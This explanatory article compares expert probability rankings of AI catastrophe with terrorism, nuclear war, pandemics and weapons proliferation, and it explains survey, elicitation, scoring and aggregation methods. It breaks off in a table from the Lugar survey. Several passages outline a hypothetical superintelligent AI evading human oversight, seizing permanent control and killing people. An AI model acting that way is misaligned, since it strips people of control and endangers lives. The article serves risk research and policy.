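# Expert rankings of catastrophic risks from AI compared with terrorism and weapons proliferation

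## What is being compared, and how the threshold changes the order

Expert rankings of catastrophic risk typically compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with war, pandemics, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), giving each danger a probability, a score or a rank. WMD include nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some surveys also count radiological weapons. Philosophers and risk researchers have made such rankings since at least the 2000s, and governments, foundations and forecasting groups now make them too.

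The demand for such comparisons comes largely from people who must divide one budget among many dangers. In 2022 the US Congress ordered a single assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the following 30 years. The result was *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), from RAND, a US research organisation. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes, but has no separate heading for terrorism. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) does include terrorist attacks, but it is a public list of dangers to one country. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) discusses weapons of mass destruction and the military use of AI alongside climate change and the collapse of biodiversity. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable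 to inform policy*, an essay against basing policy on such estimates, concedes that governments, which do not worry much about alien invasions, still have to set priorities.

### What each entry covers

"AI" can refer to two dangers: misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and loss of control, in which AI systems cause harm while acting outside anyone's effective control. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research on what could kill everyone, describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI might speed up dangerous fields such as biology faster than governments can respond. The third route, which researchers discuss most and link most directly to extinction, involves artificial general intelligence, a system with superhuman ability to reason and plan. If its goals differed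 from human ones, such a system might work around human oversight and alter the environment in ways that killed people, out of indifference to their survival.

Few lists define AI in the same way. The Global Challenges Foundation lists the risk as military AI. Willis and colleagues included any system that performs tasks at or near human level, along with its effects on other dangers. The UK government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, one that wears a country down over many years, and assesses it separately from the sudden events covered by its main scoring.

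The categories for the older dangers also vary in scope. Terrorism ranges from a knife attack to a non-state group with a nuclear bomb, and most lists concerned with very large death tolls cover only the upper end. Proliferation, the spread of WMD or the means to make them to more states or groups, kills nobody until someone uses a weapon, so a list based on deaths can count it only indirectly, through war or terrorism. An entry for war may cover every armed conflict or only nuclear war. Pandemics can start naturally, through a laboratory accident or through a deliberate release, and Willis and colleagues put all three under one heading. A cult that used AI to design a pathogen could therefore be listed under AI, terrorism or pandemics.

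Definitions also differ in their threshold, the amount of harm an event must do to count. The US law that Willis and colleagues worked from gives no number. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Researchers have proposed numbers but don't agree on them. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today. The US law reserves "existential risk" for human extinction, but many philosophers use the term more broadly. Michael Aird's essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) quotes the definition that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord adopted in *The Precipice*, "the destruction of humanity’s longterm potential". That covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation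 never recovers, and a permanent dystopia.

### Likelihood, severity, expected deaths and priority

A ranking by likelihood orders events by how probable they are, and a ranking by severity orders them by how much harm they would do if they happened. The two orders can be nearly opposite. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid about three kilometres across, large enough to cause global devastation, hits Earth once in roughly 10 million years. Such an impact belongs near the top of any list by severity but near the bottom of any list by likelihood. Many governments keep the two measures separate for this reason. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. A future pandemic scores high on both, with a likelihood of 5–25% and an impact in the "catastrophic" band. A national power cut is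 in the same impact band but is less likely.

To calculate expected deaths, an analyst multiplies each possible death toll by its probability and adds up the results. A small chance of an enormous toll can then outweigh a near-certainty of a smaller one, and the total may depend largely on a probability that nobody can check.

Priority for action also depends on what anyone can do about a risk. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption, whereas faster development of vaccines and treatments would reduce the toll of a pandemic. It might therefore be right to spend money on pandemics even if supervolcanoes were the larger danger. As Aird pointed out about Ord's figures, estimates of a risk's size don't account for how easily people can reduce it or how many are already trying.

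The best-known recent comparison concerns how much priority AI risk should get. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the danger of human extinction from AI to become "a global priority", alongside work on pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed. CBS News noted in *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* that the letter, which by then had more than 300 signatures, did not explain how AI would threaten humanity's existence.

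The sentence gives no probability or date. It also applies the threshold of extinction only to AI, although most of what people fear from pandemics and nuclear war falls short of extinction. The sentence called for equal attention to these risks, but the press release's headline, which put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", changed this into a claim that they are equal in size. A signatory could believe that the risks deserve equal attention without believing that they are equally large.

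### The 2008 Oxford survey

An early survey shows how much the threshold matters. Participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford (17–20 July 2008) received an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance that each danger would kill at least one million people, at least one billion, or everyone before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median, or middle, answers. The table is sorted by the million-death column, and its last column divides the extinction median by the million-death median.

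| Danger, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction relative to 1 million dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | about 1 in 25 |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 15 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 30 |
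| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 5 |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 1 in 500 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 2 |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 10 |

At a threshold of one million deaths, AI ranks seventh of the eight risks, below nuclear terrorism. At one billion, it ties for fifth with natural pandemics. At extinction, it ties for first with nanotechnology weapons (hypothetical arms built by machines that assemble matter molecule by molecule), and nuclear terrorism ranks last. AI moves up because its figure only halves between the lowest threshold and the highest, while the figure for all wars falls by a factor of about 25 and the figure for nuclear terrorism by a factor of 500.

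Taken at face value, the medians imply that if a superintelligent AI killed a million people, there would be an even chance of it killing everyone. They also imply that any AI disaster with a billion deaths would end in extinction, since the medians for those two outcomes are equal. This reading is rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people, but the contrast with nuclear terrorism is too large for that to explain.

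The likely explanation is how each danger would kill. People live in almost every environment on Earth, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a cause of extinction would have to reach virtually everyone and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A natural disease would have to spread almost everywhere and be extremely lethal, and he knows of no credible work that describes how this could happen. A large nuclear war would probably kill the most people through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. One research team he cites estimates more than 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, while another predicts much less smoke and milder effects. Even the higher estimate leaves billions alive. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, likewise said he knew of no scientific pathway from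 an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow. A terrorist group with one or two nuclear bombs would do far less harm than a nuclear winter.

The loss-of-control scenario has no comparable stopping point. A superintelligent system would still be planning and acting after the first million deaths, and could treat survivors as an obstacle. That reasoning accounts for the flat row in the table, but it concerns a kind of system that did not exist in 2008, whereas respondents had centuries of death tolls to draw on for wars and epidemics.

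Ranking the risks by expected deaths gives yet another order, with war back at the top. A minimum estimate counts each disaster at the lowest toll in its band and takes extinction as 6.7 billion deaths, about the world's population in 2008. For AI, this means a 5% chance of one million deaths plus a 5% chance of 6.7 billion, or about 335 million expected deaths. The same arithmetic gives roughly 530 million for all wars, 385 million for nanotechnology weapons, 215 million for engineered pandemics, 155 million for nuclear war and 12 million for nuclear terrorism. Almost all of AI's total comes from the 5% figure for extinction, so its place in this ranking depends on accepting that figure.

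The wording of the questions also affects the order. Respondents judged the total deaths from all wars over 92 years but only the single biggest pandemic, which tends to rank war higher at the lower thresholds. All wars include nuclear wars, so those rows overlap. The median probability of extinction is 5% for nanotechnology weapons but 4% for all wars together. These medians are consistent only if respondents pictured nanotechnology weapons being used outside war, or if different people answered the two questions. The only terrorism category is nuclear terrorism, and a terrorist release of a pathogen would count as an engineered pandemic.

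Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. If so, the medians are too high, and the effect could be greatest for speculative technologies. They also warned of cognitive biases such as unpacking bias, where people assign more probability to a danger once it is split into named parts, and the availability heuristic, where people judge an event likelier if examples come easily to mind. They give no count of respondents, and people at a conference on global catastrophe are not a representative sample of experts on war, disease or computing. The survey is therefore weak evidence of the risks themselves, though it is good evidence of how one early community thought about them.

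### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, published twelve years later, Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years. Aird, who also compiled a public database of such estimates in 2020, recorded them beside the survey's results, and the two sets compare as follows.

| Danger | 2008 survey: extinction before 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
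|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | about 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | about 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 19% | about 1 in 6 |

Ord gave no separate figure for terrorism or for war in general. His ranking matches the survey's at the top, but the gap between AI and nuclear war is much larger. The survey's respondents rated the risk from AI five times as high as the risk from nuclear war, and Ord rated it a hundred times as high. Part of the difference may come from his broader threshold, which includes outcomes short of extinction, such as AI systems taking permanent control and leaving people alive but without any say in their future.

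Ord described the figures as the right order of magnitude and said that each could easily be three times higher or lower. That gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics, so those two could change places. Nuclear war, at 0.03% to 0.3%, would stay below both. Aird doubted that anyone could know such quantities even to within a factor of ten. Ord wrote mainly about an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentioned a slow handover of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems as further threats. Aird could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" included them.

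Other estimates in Aird's database show how much such a ranking depends on who makes it. James Fodor, replying to Ord in 2020, put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over the coming century, which is one two-hundredth of Ord's figure for AI and half his figure for nuclear war. Fodor considered only one pathway and asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total of one in six is close to the survey's 19%, and that in both cases most of the total comes from new or future technology. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aird warns that many of these estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, and Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom.

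Both sets of numbers are out of date. The survey predates every modern language model, and Ord wrote when the leading research on general AI concerned game-playing programs, as he recalled in his 2024 talk. In that talk he judged that nuclear risk had risen, climate risk had fallen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new figures because no risk had changed enough to alter his rounded estimates. Later forecasting tournaments and panels are a better guide to current opinion.

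### How the time horizon changes the order

The lists cover very different periods. The UK government scores malicious risks over two years and all others over five. Willis and colleagues covered 30 years, the Oxford survey 92, and Ord 100. These differences can make percentages misleading even within one list. In the UK register, a 5% chance of an attack over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance of an accident over five years is about 1% a year.

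A longer time horizon does not by itself change which of two dangers is more likely. If a danger has a constant annual probability *p*, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*, so the danger with the larger *p* ranks higher for every *T*. The order can reverse only if the annual probability of at least one danger changes over time.

Suppose that a terrorist attack above some fixed death toll has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and that a new technology carries a 0.01% annual risk of disaster for its first ten years, while it is immature, and 0.5% after that. In the first year, the attack is twenty times as likely. Over a century, the chance of at least one attack is 18%, and the chance of a disaster from the technology is 36%. The technology's cumulative risk overtakes the attack's in the seventeenth year. These numbers are illustrative, but people who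 worry about loss of control also expect the risk to rise, because their concern is with systems more capable than those in use at the time.

A century-long estimate does not convert safely into an annual one, because the conversion treats the risk as constant. Aird's database turns Ord's total of 17% over 100 years into 0.19% a year, which helps in comparing sources. The same conversion would turn Ord's 10% for AI into about 0.1% for every year from 2020, although Ord had future systems in mind.

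The evidence also gets weaker as the forecast period lengthens, more so for some risks than for others. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that terrorism has left a long record of deaths from which analysts can extrapolate. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a useful trend. Extrapolating from them would probably give a very low probability of extinction, and it would reflect current technology instead of the systems that people fear. An expert can use the terrorism record to forecast next year, but a forecast for the year 2100 requires judging how AI will develop and how societies will respond, and past deaths are little help with either.

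Considering a longer period can also change the assessment of an old danger such as war. In *The Precipice*, Ord called war between great powers that decade "almost unthinkable", but added that "a century is a long time". In his 2024 talk, he said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, and that the situation was markedly worse than anyone had anticipated when he was writing the book.

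## How experts' probabilities are elicited and combined

Most of the figures compared so far came from one author's judgment or from a single questionnaire at a conference. Expert elicitation is a more structured way to get judgments, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise it, in a 1975 study of reactor safety that exposed large differences of opinion. Specialists in nuclear safety then developed ways to check and combine expert judgments that other fields later adopted.

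Researchers on catastrophic risk have mostly used simpler methods. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 66 sources and found that 45% relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source that discussed AI was in that group. Models also depend on judgment. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

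### From the question to the estimate

A full elicitation begins with a question whose answer can be checked later. It specifies an event, a minimum death toll, a deadline and a rule for deciding what caused the deaths. One example is "Will an event caused mainly by an AI system kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100?"

Experts can interpret even a carefully worded question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US group, defined powerful AI as systems that outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Sceptics and worried forecasters gave nearly the same probability that such systems would exist by 2100. But Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thought they might have pictured different levels of ability, as he explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts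 think about existential risks*. A dry run can catch some of these ambiguities. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend giving one or two specialists all the questions and documents beforehand.

The organisers then choose a panel. Reputation is a poor guide to who will be accurate. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which members' ratings of one another matched their experience and publication records but not their accuracy on test questions.

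The next step is training, because people who know a subject may not be well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state may not match how often the events happen. Beard and colleagues write that a few hours of basic training can teach most people to estimate their own uncertainty reliably. Few people who published subjective estimates of existential risk reported such training. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) also want forecasters to practise on simulated worlds with probabilities below 1%, a range that people seldom use in daily life.

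Each expert then answers alone. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out, and experts who hear a senior colleague's number first no longer make independent errors. Once the private answers are in, the experts share their reasons and answer again, and the analyst combines the final answers. Sharing reasons can correct a misread question or spread a useful fact, but it can also spread a mistake. Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

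### One-shot surveys, Delphi studies and the IDEA protocol

A one-shot survey asks people for their estimates once, without discussion or a chance to revise, so it can reach thousands of respondents. Beard and colleagues found that simple surveys are the most common way to forecast existential risk from AI, though the quality of these surveys varies. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, randomly assigns different versions of its questions to see whether wording changes the result. Its *FAQ* on survey methods reports that three versions of a question about very bad outcomes from AI all had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. One version covered only the next hundred years. It should have drawn lower answers than a version with no time limit, unless respondents expected nearly all of the danger to come within the century. The similar medians may therefore reflect inattention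 to the time limit as well as stable views.

Survey results can also be biased if the people who reply differ from those who do not. About 17% of the researchers who received the group's 2022 survey answered it. Suppose that a fifth of a field is worried about AI, and that 34% of the worried researchers reply but only 13% of the others do. The overall response rate is then about 17%, and worried researchers supply about 40% of the answers, twice their share of the field. Worried researchers could instead be underrepresented, for example if they were busier than the others. Only information about the people who did not reply can show whether the results are biased, and in which direction.

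In a Delphi study, experts anonymously submit estimates and reasons, see the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds, usually with the aim of moving towards agreement. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the method in 2026 to assess risks from AI. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent colleague, but people can still move towards the middle because it looks safe, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group has learned anything. Beard and colleagues nevertheless want risk researchers to use Delphi studies more, since the usual alternative is an individual opinion or a simple poll.

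The IDEA protocol has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the question and gives a private first estimate. The experts then discuss the anonymised results with a facilitator, and each makes a second private estimate. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, so the spread of their final estimates shows how far they still differ.

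| Method | Contact between experts | Rounds | Usual way of combining | Test on known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot survey | None | One | Median | No |
| Delphi study | Anonymous exchange of answers and reasons | Two or more | Consensus, or an average if none emerges | No |
| IDEA protocol | Discussion between two private estimates | Two | Average of the second estimates | Optional |
| Cooke's classical model | Little or none in the original version | One | Average weighted by performance | Required |

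### Cooke's classical model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the classical model in 1988 because the other methods give a poor judge of uncertainty as much influence as a good one. Experts answer target questions, which ask for the unknown quantities the study is about, and calibration questions from the same field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If these are 200, 500 and 2,000 deaths, the expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 200, an even chance that it is below 500, and a 5% chance that it is above 2,000.

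An expert who answers ten calibration questions this way should expect one true value to fall outside the stated ranges. Colson and Cooke calculate that bad luck alone would give a good expert three or more misses 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time.

The model's calibration score extends this reasoning to all four intervals that the percentiles create. The shares of true values that should fall in them are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares that actually do, over *M* calibration questions. Hanea and Nane give the test statistic as:

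*D* = 2*M* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

*D* is zero when the shares match, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score, Cal, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions and shares of (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), *D* is 0.89 and Cal is 0.83, the highest score that ten questions allow. An overconfident expert with shares of (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) has a *D* of 15 and a Cal of about 0.002.

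An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness:

Inf = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

Here *r*ₖ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that interval *k* covers, and the analyst averages the result over the questions. Inf is high when the expert puts most of the probability in a small part of that range. For a quantity between 0 and 100, percentiles at values of 5, 15 and 25 score 1.21, while percentiles at 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.

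The weight of expert *i* is that expert's share of the panel's combined scores:

*w*ᵢ = (Calᵢ × Infᵢ) / Σⱼ (Calⱼ × Infⱼ)

Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get a weight of zero. The analyst picks the cut-off that makes the combined forecast perform best on the calibration questions. Within a panel, informativeness usually varies by a factor of about three, while calibration varies by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

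The weighting can be severe, as in a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe. Nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in a hundred million. The expert with the most informative ranges had the worst calibration. Two experts received 65% and 35% of the weight, and the other seven received none. The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weighted one. Both methods gave similar median estimates of ecological damage, but the equal-weighted ranges were on average 34% wider.

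Other panels show the same lack of calibration. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, and only 87 of the roughly 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. Performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 31 of the 33 studies. That comparison favours Cooke's method, because it tests the weights on the same questions that produced them. A fairer test computes the weights from some of the calibration questions and scores the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights still scored better in 26 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted forecasts about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, although they were somewhat less well calibrated.

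Averaging the experts' percentiles is quicker than averaging their full probability distributions, but it produced calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging percentiles adds more prediction error when experts are weighted equally than when they are weighted by performance.

Cooke's model would be hard to apply to a ranking of AI against terrorism or nuclear war. It handles continuous quantities, such as a number of deaths, while most questions about catastrophe are about whether an event will happen. A yes-or-no version exists, but Hanea and Nane report few applications, and it needs many more calibration questions. The model also depends on skill at calibration questions carrying over to the target questions. An analyst could test terrorism experts on unpublished attack statistics, but it is unclear what test would identify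 experts who understand an AI system that nobody has built. Colson and Cooke warn that expert judgment does not suit fields without related measurements, and that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on human behaviour.

### Scoring rules and very small probabilities

Forecasting tournaments judge answers to yes-or-no questions with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The usual example is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. For someone who believes the chance is *q*, the expected score from reporting *f* is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *f* equals *q*. If the rule instead used the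 absolute difference between *f* and *o*, someone who believed the chance was 30% would get the best expected score by reporting zero.

Two experts can disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of a catastrophe and still receive almost the same Brier score. If one gives it a 0.1% chance, the other gives it 1%, and it does not happen, their scores are 0.001² = 0.000001 and 0.01² = 0.0001. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

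The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them somewhat better. Scores closer to zero are better under this rule too.

| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Logarithmic score, no event | Logarithmic score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 |

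Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer the logarithmic rule for existential risks. If the event happens, this rule penalises the lower of two forecasts much more, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster can recover from having called something impossible. Scores under either rule are not very informative until some events happen. If the true chance were 1%, a hundred independent questions would produce no events 37% of the time. If it were 0.1%, they would produce none 90% of the time. At a true chance of 1%, it takes about 300 questions for the probability of seeing no events to fall below 5%.

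Some scholars prefer an asymmetric rule, because underestimating an existential risk does more damage than overestimating it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that this would mix advocacy with forecasting and make forecasters lose credibility. They want forecasters to report honest probabilities and policymakers to decide afterwards how cautious to be given the stakes.

### Questions that resolve too late

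Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, and forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to guide decisions today. One substitute is to score forecasts of earlier, related events. In a conditional tree, forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe, then estimate it again assuming that some earlier event has or has not happened. If the two estimates differ widely, the earlier event is a useful warning sign, and its forecast can be scored within a few years. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed such trees for AI risk, with measures of how informative each question would be. The approach still depends on judgment, because nobody can check that the warning sign is linked to the catastrophe as the forecasters think.

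Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome is not available. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Because the other team consists of careful forecasters trying to find the right answer, the best way to predict their median should be to look for the right answer too.

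The paper gives a small example of how this could go wrong. Three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. If everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the modelling, the others can win only by doing it too, provided that everyone who does it expects to reach the same answer.

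That proviso is a problem for AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a project in which sceptical and worried participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and converged very little. Forecasters who expect such disagreement have to guess who is on the other team as well as what is true. They also have a reason to leave out evidence the other team may not know about. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue that large teams reduce this second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

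In their randomised experiment, forecasters who used reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group with no incentive for accuracy. The researchers could measure accuracy only because the questions had answers they could check. The experiment therefore supports using reciprocal scoring to encourage effort and honesty, but cannot show that the method produces accurate forecasts for the year 2100. In a second study, teams of superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in short-term forecasting tournaments, ranked 13 US government policies by their expected effect on COVID-19 deaths. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that teams using the method may agree because they share a misconception.

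### Percentages and "1 in X" answers

People's estimates of a small probability can depend more on the format they answer in than on what they know about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 US college graduates alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it ran in 2022. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of known probabilities and then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

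| Chance before 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number or scale comes first to mind. A percentage scale suggests whole numbers from 1 to 99, and 1% already feels low. The follow-up introduced both a new format and a list of examples, several with very long odds, so it cannot show which change mattered more. It also cannot show which set of answers is closer to the truth. A person who answers 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another probably has no firm estimate.

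Experts and superforecasters use probabilities more often and may have settled views, so the effect on them could be much smaller. But even a tenfold reduction in their estimates would change how a government should read their answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical essay, cites the 750,000-fold gap as a reason to look closely at the wording of the institute's later questions about AI progress. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

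The order of the risks may be more reliable than the numbers. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in "1 in X" odds. This ratio is only a rough measure, but it changed little even though both medians were more than half a million times lower in the "1 in X" format. A ranking is therefore more reliable when every risk uses the same format. Comparing a percentage that AI researchers gave in a survey with odds that an astronomer calculated for an asteroid impact could make AI seem far more likely to cause a catastrophe, for reasons unrelated to either danger.

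### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

After the last round, the experts' answers have to be combined into one. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that each of three dangers will kill at least 10% of humanity before 2100. The forecasts below are invented, and each row lists them from lowest to highest.

| Danger | Five forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
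| AI | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 30% | **7.3%** | 1% | 1.6% |
| Nuclear war | 0.2%, 0.5%, 4%, 5%, 6% | 3.1% | **4%** | 1.7% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% | 2.8% | 3% | **2.7%** |

With the same expert estimates, AI ranks first by the mean, nuclear war by the median, and an engineered pandemic by the geometric mean of odds.

To calculate the last column, the analyst turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root:

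*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The combined probability is then *O*/(1 + *O*). For AI, the five odds are 0.0010, 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Their geometric mean is 0.0163, which gives a probability of 1.6%.

Each method handles extreme forecasts differently. A single forecast of 30% accounts for more than four fifths of the mean for AI, and without it the mean would fall to 1.65%. The median would stay at 1% even if the highest forecast rose to 90%. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low forecasts. If the lowest forecast for AI were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean would drop from 1.6% to 0.4%, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero.

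The mean makes sense if any of the five experts might be right and nobody can tell which. A policymaker who took that view would have to allow for a one-in-five chance that the danger is 30%. The median limits the effect of careless or strategic answers, but it also discards the information in a well-founded minority view. The geometric mean suits cases where experts' estimates differ by multiples, such as 0.1% against 1%. It also responds consistently to new evidence, so if a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too. Beard and colleagues cite studies in which methods that gave more weight to outlying opinions outperformed simple averages.

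Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the XPT's short-run forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. That result supports using the median rather than one expert's forecast, but it cannot show which formula for combining forecasts is best for a danger that has never occurred.

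The choice of formula matters most when opinions are far apart, as they are on AI. In the project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, the worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. If the two figures are weighted equally, the mean gives 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.8%.

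## What weapons specialists say about nuclear, biological and terrorist attacks

Specialists in weapons of mass destruction also disagree widely. Estimates of the chance that terrorists will explode a nuclear bomb within ten years have ranged from almost zero to about 90%. The specialists disagree even though they have far more history to draw on than people who study AI. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and a Japanese cult killed commuters with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

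### The Lugar Survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and in preventing the spread of WMD. Eighty-five replied, including former defence secretaries, weapons inspectors and a former director of the CIA. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) lists their names but not who gave which answer. Lugar picked people from the political right and left whose opinions he valued, and he warned that the result was not a scientific poll.

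The survey asked for the probability of four kinds of attack, anywhere in the world, within five and ten years.

| Attack | Five years: mean | Five years: median | Ten years: mean | Ten years: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: any attack "involving a nuclear explosion" | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological: major terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
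| Chemical: major terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
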